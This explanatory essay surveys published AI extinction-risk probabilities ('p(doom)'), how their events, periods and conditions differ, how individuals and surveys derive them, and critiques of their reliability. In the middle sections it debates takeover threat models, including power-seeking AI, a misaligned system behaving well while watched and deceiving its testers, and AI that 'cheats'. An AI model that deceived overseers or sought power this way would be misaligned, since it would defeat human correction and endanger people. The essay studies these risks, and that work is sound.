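# Extinction-risk probability estimates and the effects of claiming near-certainty

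## What a published probability of doom refers to

People who build artificial intelligence (AI), and people who want to stop them, often state a probability that the technology will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. They call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Published values range from under 0.01% to over 99.9%. Some are personal estimates by Nobel laureates, company heads and campaigners, and others are averages over panels of researchers or forecasters. Journalists compile the figures into ranked lists, and campaigners cite them as a reason to halt AI development.

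The people listed in a league table of doom probabilities are mostly estimating different things, although the table suggests otherwise. A reader needs to know what each person was assigning a probability to before asking whether the figure is right or how it affects the people who hear it.

### Credence, odds and calibration

A p(doom) is a *credence*, which is a degree of belief written as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. Suppose a woman has lost her keys, and is as willing to bet that they are in her coat as she is to bet on drawing a red ball from a bag of seven red and three white balls. Her credence that the keys are in the coat is 0.7. The keys are either there or not, so the 0.7 describes the state of her knowledge.

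*Odds* express the same belief as a ratio, in her case 7 to 3. They are most useful near the ends of the scale, where large differences look small as percentages. Going from 50% to 51% hardly changes the odds, but going from 99% to 99.99%, also a change of about one point, raises them from 99 to 1 up to 9,999 to 1 and makes the claimed chance of being wrong about a hundred times smaller.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's stated probabilities and what then happens. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, but human extinction can happen at most once. Cosmos Institute's essay *Not Even Wrong* compares p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 calculated from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in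 the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but nobody has records of civilisations that built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer whose own figure is one of the most cited, told CNN that anybody who estimates such a probability is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Such a guess can still be someone's honest credence, and people often act on their credences.

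### From a forum comment to the headlines

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum whose members often attach probabilities to their beliefs. He used it to mean the probability that the world would end from any cause, not just AI. Tyler wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and one of his guesses was that they wanted attention.

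The term stayed forum jargon for over a decade, and it is unclear how it spread from Tyler's comment to AI researchers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used it in a published discussion in 2021, possibly without having seen the earlier comment. Others assumed it came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known pessimist about AI. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* is partly an attempt to correct that impression. Yudkowsky wishes people would stop using the term.

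The press picked it up in 2023. That March, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a CBS interviewer asked Hinton for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed and put it between "naught percent and 100 percent", adding only that it was "not inconceivable" (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*). In July, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2023) wrote in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* that executives and safety researchers had spent months offering predictions dubbed "P(doom)".

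Estimates of extinction risk reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that researchers routinely calculate such odds.

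### Event, period, condition and viewpoint

In 2023 three prominent AI researchers each gave a figure of about 20%, but for different events. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI risk, quotes all three. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton, meant the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, meant the chance that most humans die within ten years of somebody building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind was answering an interviewer who asked how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100.

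Estimates differ most obviously in the *event* they refer to. *Disambiguating Doom*, another LessWrong post, lists several possible meanings of "doom", including the death of billions, the death of every human, and an "existential disaster", in which the future loses much or all of its potential value whether or not anyone dies. The choice of event can more than double a figure. Alongside his 20% for most humans dying, Christiano gave 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future over the same ten years.

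The event being estimated also varies between reports. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes Hinton giving a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over". A later article in Fortune (2026) attaches the same range to human extinction within three decades. Hinton may have said both, but a reader of only one article would not know that the range had also been applied to the other event.

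A reader's comment under Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) shows how two people can misunderstand each other when they define doom differently. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity loses control of its future. Bob says 5%, meaning extinction, because he can't see why AIs would kill everyone. Both expect humanity to lose control, and neither is much worried about extinction. But Alice concludes that Bob puts loss of control at 5%, when he would put it at 95%. They never discuss their real disagreement, which is that Bob thinks having AI is worth losing control.

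Speakers differ as much over the period their estimates cover. Hubinger's figure covers a decade and Krakovna's runs to the end of the century. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% over "an undefined time period". According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future. A longer period can raise a probability but not lower it, so someone who says 10% for the next decade may well be more pessimistic than someone who says 50% for all time. PauseAI, a group campaigning for a halt to AI development, acknowledges in its *List of p(doom) values* that speakers often leave out the time horizon.

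Many published figures are conditional. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", assuming that such AI arrives. People tend to leave out this kind of assumption when they copy the number into a list.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2050, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if somebody does. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI, her probability that superintelligence arrives by 2050 and causes a catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. She can truthfully publish either 50%, her conditional estimate, or 30%, her unconditional one. If she is also sure that superintelligence will arrive eventually, and thinks a late arrival would be just as dangerous, her unconditional estimate for all time is also 50%.

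Inferring someone's beliefs from the number is harder still. The same 30% could come from someone who gives superintelligence only a 30% chance of arriving by 2050 but thinks it is certain to be fatal if it does. These two people would publish the same figure but disagree about whether research could make superintelligence safe, which is much of what anyone deciding on a policy would want to ask them.

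A condition can also concern what people do about the danger. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to single p(doom) figures on this ground in *If Anyone Builds It*, the book behind the quotations page. One person may give a high figure because he thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because she thinks it can but won't. If the public mistakes the second view for the first, they warn, the numbers could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. One LessWrong commenter put the chance that no human is alive in a hundred years at 93%, but at 2% if all AI research magically stopped. The LessWrong post *In partial defence of p(doom)* gives its author's figure as about 80%. Most of the remaining 20% comes from the hope that the US government will stop everyone on the planet from building superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely, so without that hope the figure would be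 close to certainty.

The most famous near-certain claim is conditional. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The title leaves open how likely anyone is to build it, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make sure that nobody does. Lists of p(doom) estimates omit this condition. The one that Sean Thomas printed in *The Spectator* in 2024 puts Yudkowsky at over 99%, with no event, period or condition beside the number. Yudkowsky's first complaint about p(doom), in the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, is that a useful figure would be "action-conditional". Hinton once claimed that Yudkowsky is 99.999% confident, but the book's website denies this and calls that degree of confidence insane.

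The last difference is whose view the number expresses. In a question-and-answer session in June 2024 at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, Hinton said he thinks the existential risk is more than 50%, but doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He said a figure that took account of the opinions of everybody he knows would be 10% to 20%. The higher number is his independent impression, based only on his own reasoning, and the lower is his all-things-considered estimate, which also gives weight to people who disagree. The If Anyone Builds It page prints only the higher number, and Axios only the lower. Both report him accurately, but hardly any other speakers say which kind of estimate they are giving.

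The table below lists ten claims from across the range. The entries for Hendrycks, Hinton, Christiano, Legg and Krakovna follow their own words as quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, plus a lower figure that Hinton gave in the same session. Hubinger's entry follows the post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The figure for the developer known as 15, who founded the voice-synthesis site 15.ai, also comes from a post on X. The figures for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, are second-hand.

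| Speaker and date | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, as reported in 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | None in Axios; 100 years in another list | None stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | No number; stated as certain | Everyone dies | None stated | **Conditional:** somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's |
| Hendrycks, 2023 | Over 80% | "Doom", undefined | None stated | None stated |
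| Hinton, 2024 | Over 50% (own view); 10–20% (weighing others' views) | "Existential threat" | None stated | None stated |
| Christiano, 2023 | 46%; 20% | Future irreversibly messed up; most humans die | Ten years after powerful AI | Somebody builds powerful AI |
| Legg, 2011 | 5% to 50% | Human extinction | One year after human-level AI | Somebody builds human-level AI |
| Krakovna, 2023 | About 20% | AI kills Krakovna herself | Before 2100 | None stated |
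| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None stated |
| 15, 2026 | Under 1% | Human extinction from AI | By 2100 | None; counts on people intervening |
| LeCun, 2024 | Under 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | None stated | None stated |

Four of these claims are near-certain in one direction or the other, and only the book's is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. The claim from 15 comes with nearly the opposite assumption, that people will always find ways to intervene. The two don't contradict each other, because somebody could believe both that superintelligence would kill everyone and that governments will stop anyone from building it. LeCun's percentage is different again, because the remark PauseAI prints beside his name is a comparison (less likely than an asteroid).

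### Whether the term is worth keeping

King thinks that people who worry about AI should drop the term entirely, partly because it is ambiguous. Two people may argue over their numbers when they really disagree about whether today's language models can lead to human-level AI at all, whether such AI would quickly become superintelligent, or how hard superintelligence would be to align. King calls his case speculation, informed by a great deal of arguing on Twitter. It is perceptive about how these arguments go wrong but includes no data about audiences.

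King also thinks that quoting a p(doom) fails to persuade people. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of extinction by AI odd, and when they hear the two together, they reject both. Opponents call the number made up, and the conversation ends in a dispute about the philosophy of probability. He argues that people who warned of climate change and nuclear war mostly kept their probabilities to academic settings and used ordinary words with the public.

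He also complains that the term has become a shibboleth, a word that marks its user as one of the group, and that some people state a high figure to show they belong. That gives them a reason to state a number they don't believe. It also gives outsiders the label "doomer", which they can use to dismiss the whole group when one member argues badly.

Yudkowsky agrees with much of this, and compares the number's social role to that of a "weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. One reader of *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* asked whether that meant a treaty or a single company's policy. Others objected that policies usually reduce a risk without eliminating it, so the substitute question still requires a probability.

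The defence of p(doom) is that even a rough number is more informative than "serious risk". *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes using the number to decide what to talk about. On this view, someone at an AI company who answers below 1% probably hasn't met the arguments, while someone who answers 80% has, so the conversation can move on to what that person should be doing. A low figure doesn't always indicate ignorance, since LeCun has certainly met the arguments, but the number still works as a way to choose the topic.

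People can endorse the same statement about extinction risk while holding very different views of how large the risk is. A 2023 statement declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, signed it and puts his probability of doom at over 80%. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, also signed it, but when Fortune asked for her odds she said "It's not zero" and that anything beyond that would be guessing. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark gave a probability of over 90% and Ball gave one under 0.1%. Knowing those figures makes much of their disagreement about regulation easier to understand.

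Even if such guesses are accurate only to within a factor of ten, they still rule out some probabilities. One reader commented under King's post that they are only that accurate, so any figure amounts to "somewhere between 0 and 100%". But the range is narrower than that when the factor is applied to the odds. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Odds ten times lower are 1 to 90, or about 1%, and odds ten times higher are 10 to 9, or about 53%. This range is very wide, but LeCun's and Yampolskiy's estimates are both well outside it.

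A probability of doom is useful for little more than sorting people coarsely until the speaker specifies the event, the period and the condition. That takes one sentence, so ambiguity is the easier of King's complaints to fix. Arguments on Twitter are poor evidence for his other complaint, that the number puts the public off.

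## How one person arrives at a figure

A person who has defined the event, the period and the condition must still choose a probability, and few people who publish one explain how they arrived at it. The methods they do describe are much less rigorous than those used for weather forecasts or insurance premiums. These methods also differ so much that the choice of method partly determines the answer.

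### Multiplying the steps

The best-documented personal estimate comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he considered a catastrophe in which AI systems with faulty objectives seek power and permanently take it from humanity. He split this scenario into six premises and gave each a probability. He chose 2070 as the deadline so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He left out other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

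Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, so Carlsmith can multiply the probabilities together. The last column shows what his final answer would be if he raised the probability in that row by ten percentage points and left the others unchanged.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Final answer if this premise rises ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
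| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 6.4% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
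| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The product is about 5%. Changing one premise by ten percentage points makes little difference, but changes in the same direction compound. Raising all six by ten points (the last can only go up to 100%) gives 12.7%, and lowering them all by ten gives 1.6%. So someone slightly more worried than Carlsmith at every step gets a figure nearly eight times that of someone slightly less worried. When Carlsmith tried his own high and low values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

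The two premises at 40% lower the figure the most. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system whose aims were right in all circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and he is unsure how hard that is to achieve. On the second premise, that humanity loses power altogether, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from the end of human control.

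In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to over 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which premise he had come to think more likely, and "over 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. A commenter in the forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complains that writers on AI risk often give only a lower bound because it is easier to defend, and that readers then anchor on the lowest number in the writer's range.

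Working in steps lets people argue about one premise at a time and look for evidence on it. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to closely related claims and examines some of them.

Multiplying single numbers hides how unsure the author is about each one. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, took this uncertainty into account and got a best estimate of 1.6%. Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. But someone can believe that and still think a catastrophe is far more than 3% likely. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 50%. She thinks the risk is probably below 3%, but to decide what to do about it she needs her overall credence in a catastrophe,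 which is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5, or about 21%.

Bengio's 20% came from a much shorter calculation. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a greater than 50% chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying those gives more than 25%, so his other inputs must have lowered the result a little. Bengio also counted people misusing AI, which Carlsmith's six premises don't cover.

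Christiano added instead of multiplying. He got his 46% for an irreversibly messed-up future as follows:

- 22% for an AI takeover, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for the smarter systems that those systems build later.
- 9% for most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war.
- 15% for humanity ruining its future in some other way while technology changes very fast, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia.

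His 20% for most humans dying is the same 9% plus 11% for deaths in a takeover. So he expected most people to survive for at least ten years after a takeover in roughly half of cases.

This shows what the 46% includes, but not why takeover should get 22% rather than 5%. Christiano called the numbers best guesses with "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. A commenter who tried the same exercise reached 31% for doom and set aside 33% for outcomes that fitted none of his categories. Many of his numbers were close to Christiano's, but he suspected this mostly showed how little information such numbers contain.

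### Many routes to one outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares support their claim of near-certainty with a different kind of argument. They argue that almost everything that could happen once somebody builds superintelligence ends with everyone dead. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) put Yudkowsky's prediction at "north of 99%" and wondered whether it reflected monomania or an especially thorough engagement with the problem, but the argument is a better guide to the figure than either guess about his character.

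Soares's unconditional figure is less extreme. He puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. Presumably most of his remaining doubt is about whether anyone will build superintelligence in that time.

The argument begins with the claim that training doesn't control what an AI system ends up aiming at. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, but they don't specify its aims, and many different aims could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. They think a system trained to be helpful will similarly aim at things that accompanied being helpful during training but don't afterwards.

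Carlsmith answers that the aims don't have to be exactly right. He thinks that selecting very strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, provided people keep some control over what the system can do later. The usual objection is that a system with the wrong aims has good reason to behave well while people are watching. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen, but only with a fairly particular kind of system, one that cares about being deployed, has enough to gain from deployment, and fools people who are looking for deception.

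Christiano raises a different objection, that an AI that takes over may still care a small amount about humans. He thinks this is the main reason people might survive. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that healthy, free humans are very unlikely to be the best way of satisfying a set of alien preferences. Their reply is convincing for preferences drawn at random, but less so for systems trained on human writing and human approval, where some concern for people might persist in a distorted form.

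Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, a sceptical commentary from September 2026, acknowledges that AI often does things its makers didn't intend, and fairly often "cheats". This is evidence that training controls behaviour imperfectly, but much weaker evidence that the aims a system ends up with would lead it to kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), who decline to give a probability, warn against this kind of leap in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, because support for one step of a pathway doesn't automatically support the rest.

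The next claim is that humanity gets no second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they can practise only on AI systems too weak to take over. The first system strong enough to take over will also be the first real test of whether their methods work on such a system, and if the methods fail, nobody will survive to fix them.

Carlsmith thinks that failures might instead grow in severity while people can still contain them. AI systems might steal money or seize control of infrastructure, and governments would respond with new laws or even bans. He points out that countries like the US cut back nuclear power after high-profile accidents, and that people have refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. According to IBTimes UK, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, similarly concluded that an extinction threat would develop slowly enough for humanity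 to respond.

Carlsmith also sees how this could go wrong. Capabilities might grow too fast, especially if AI increasingly automates AI research. Patient systems might behave well until they were likely to win, and competition would put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump either, since some system will be the first that could win even if progress is gradual. But gradual progress would give engineers more practice on systems only slightly weaker than that one. It is uncertain how much this practice would help, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99% sure that it wouldn't be enough.

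The last part of the argument is that the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but she knows she will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would be in her position, so being unable to say how a superintelligence would kill everyone is no reason to doubt that it would. But chess has fixed rules, and the beginner knows she will lose because strong players have beaten weak ones in many past games, while nobody has observed a contest between humans and a superintelligence.

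The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that intelligence is a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can only learn about the world by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument depends only on this trend continuing until AI passes humans. Alexander is right that the comparison makes sense. But he hasn't addressed the point about experiments, which matters because an AI that has to wait for laboratory results can't win as quickly as a chess program.

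A superintelligence could also win without killing everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humans live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain why none of them would survive or adapt. Soares's explanation is that a superintelligence reshaping the planet around its objectives could make it uninhabitable without hunting anyone down. This would kill everyone if the reshaping went that far.

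The argument gives good reasons to think that superintelligence would be very dangerous, but each step depends on something nobody has been able to check. Christiano once compared figures with a commenter who put the risk at 95% or more if society made no effective response. On a roughly similar assumption, Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at about 50%. He had little sympathy for people who were confident either that the problem would be real and hard to fix or that it wouldn't. Anyone who claims near-certainty must also allow for the chance that the argument is faulty.

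### The multiple-stage fallacy and its mirror image

Yudkowsky thinks calculations like Carlsmith's are biased towards low answers, and he calls the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In a well-known example from August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year.

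Multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps can give too low a figure, partly because people are reluctant to call any single step nearly certain. The answer then falls as the list gets longer. At 80% a step, six steps give 26% and ten give 11%, even if the extra steps only describe the same event in more detail. People also find it hard to imagine, when estimating a later step, that the earlier ones have really happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. The event may also happen in a way that skips a listed step.

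Carlsmith tried to answer this criticism by rewriting his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also agrees that his product is a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. But he points out that using only one or two premises has its own bias, because some events really do require many conditions, and a short list of premises hides how many things have to go wrong.

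The opposite mistake is to count only the routes to disaster. Suppose a man lists ten ways AI could destroy humanity, gives each a 20% chance, and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. His sister lists ten ways humanity could avert disaster, also at 20% each, and gets an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. The two estimates can't both be right. A ban on building superintelligence would close many of his routes at once, and an AI that deceived its testers might defeat several of her safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly say that anyone estimating overall risk must look at alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities.

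Yudkowsky and Soares think that the routes share a cause, a superintelligence whose aims nobody chose, and that it would find another route if one were blocked. Their near-certainty is therefore only as secure as their claims about that superintelligence, and describing more routes would not make it more secure.

### Judgement without a model

Most published figures have no calculation behind them. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that Hinton, in a recent BBC interview, said that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *If Anyone Builds It* quotes a 2023 exchange with Jan Leike, who co-leads alignment science at Anthropic. His interviewer guessed more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike said he would probably give the same range.

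A person can reason carefully without a formula. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The writer starts from the trend in how long a task AI can complete, then shifts his estimate earlier in case AI speeds up AI research and later in case progress hits a wall. The method doesn't specify how large each adjustment should be. Some of the remaining probability covers the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". These estimates are for a milestone rather than doom, but people often estimate the risk of doom in much the same way.

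Judgements like these can also change quickly. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* updates a post from just over a year earlier, in which the same writer gave a figure of 3.38%. The earlier post also exists under the title *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*. In it, he said he wasn't confident of the answer and was setting out all his assumptions to help himself think and to make discussion easier. That is a good reason to publish the working, but the two decimal places don't mean much.

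In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (October 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers described trying to work out a view almost from the beginning. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. He thinks of the debate as having layers, with people's immediate arguments at the bottom, the standard rejoinders above them, then the rejoinders to those, and so on. Nearly all his own reasons for dismissing the risk had come from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he had argued to Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. A standard rejoinder, which Sienicki and Sienicki also give, is that a system pursuing an objective can do great harm without being conscious or hostile.

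On this picture, a person's figure depends partly on the layer at which they stop reading. Gowers admits that he had avoided the subject, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book in particular, because he feared that being convinced would bring moral responsibilities he didn't want. When he did read the book, he finished it within a day and found it better than he had expected. He still calls himself "far too uncertain" to persuade anybody of a particular position. But he calculates that reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is true whether the total risk is 2% or 50%.

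Some critics think the wide spread of the guesses shows they are worthless. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), says predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the low estimates of experienced forecasters are probably closer to the truth. She may be right about that, but she couldn't judge which estimates are more accurate if we knew nothing about the risk.

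### Whether anything grounds these figures

The most thorough critique is AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They wrote it in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026, adding a preface in which they say that today's estimates are no more rigorous. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

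Induction needs a *reference class*, a set of similar past events. A car insurer can look at accidents involving similar drivers, but no past event resembles the arrival of superintelligence. People have used the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither is much evidence of whether humans could control a superintelligence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects that counting the people AI has already killed would give a very low probability, but only for today's technology, not the future technology that people are worried about.

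Deduction needs a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and can use physics to work out roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop. That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

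Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record isn't enough reason to trust someone's estimate of AI risk, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI and records can't reveal exaggeration of very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better.

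That thought experiment is a strong reason not to trust anyone's record to distinguish 1% from 0.01%, but it applies less to the figures people argue about most. By the scaling that Narayanan and Kapoor give in a footnote, roughly a thousand forecasts would reveal the error of a forecaster who never gave a probability below 20%. For claims of 20% or 90%, then, the critique depends mainly on whether forecasting skill carries over to questions about AI, which nobody knows.

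The critique also applies more to some steps of a calculation than to others. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of clearly defined AI milestones can be useful. Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build a certain kind of AI by 2070, is close to such a milestone, and new evidence about it arrives every year. His premises about whether such systems will seek power, and whether people will stop them, are much harder to ground. He and Yudkowsky also disagree most about those premises.

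Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction-risk estimates lack support and that policymakers may mistake them for the output of a tested method. They say they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, but this criticism does not address their argument.

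Policymakers can't avoid acting on a probability. Carlsmith writes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no forecast. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost a country $1 trillion and halve the risk of extinction, and its government values avoiding extinction at $1,000 trillion. If only costs and benefits matter, rejecting the restriction makes sense only if the risk is below 0.2%. A government that rejects it is acting as though the risk were that low, even if it never discussed a number.

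Molly Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, adds in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that writing probabilities down lets others check over time who predicts AI progress well. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) argues in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* that people who confidently dismiss the risk must either be sure it is negligible or think we should ignore a risk that isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable. His argument doesn't require a precise p(doom). In his view, a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that we can't be confident of surviving would justify precautions.

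Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. One of their readers objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high.

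Their better defence is that a government can legitimately limit people's freedom only if it gives them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject, and a stranger's hunch of 10% doesn't provide one. The reply about implicit bets doesn't answer this, because needing to act on some probability doesn't make any particular number credible. But that need does mean a government can't treat the lack of a credible number as evidence that the risk is low.

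## How surveys and forecasting panels produce a figure

Because one person's figure depends so much on method and mood, several organisations ask many people and publish an average. Averaging helps when people's mistakes are independent, because high and low guesses offset each other, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the whole panel shares. The organisers have to decide whom to ask, how to word the question and how to summarise the answers. The medians of the best-known panels range from 0.38% to 25% for roughly similar events, and much of that gap comes from whom the organisers asked.

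### The main surveys and panels

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and about 15% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of these 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers randomly assigned respondents to different versions of some questions. The extinction question had three versions, all of which covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", where disempowerment means losing control of our own future.

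| What the 2023 respondents gave a probability to | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but only published it in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Removing people they had invited by mistake left 1,580. On the question with no time limit and no stated cause, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, meaning about half of the researchers answered between 1%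 and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It recruited 88 *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments on questions whose outcomes are now known, and specialists in several risks, including 29 in AI. It paid participants to argue with each other. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%.

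The highest median comes from people who work on these risks. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%.

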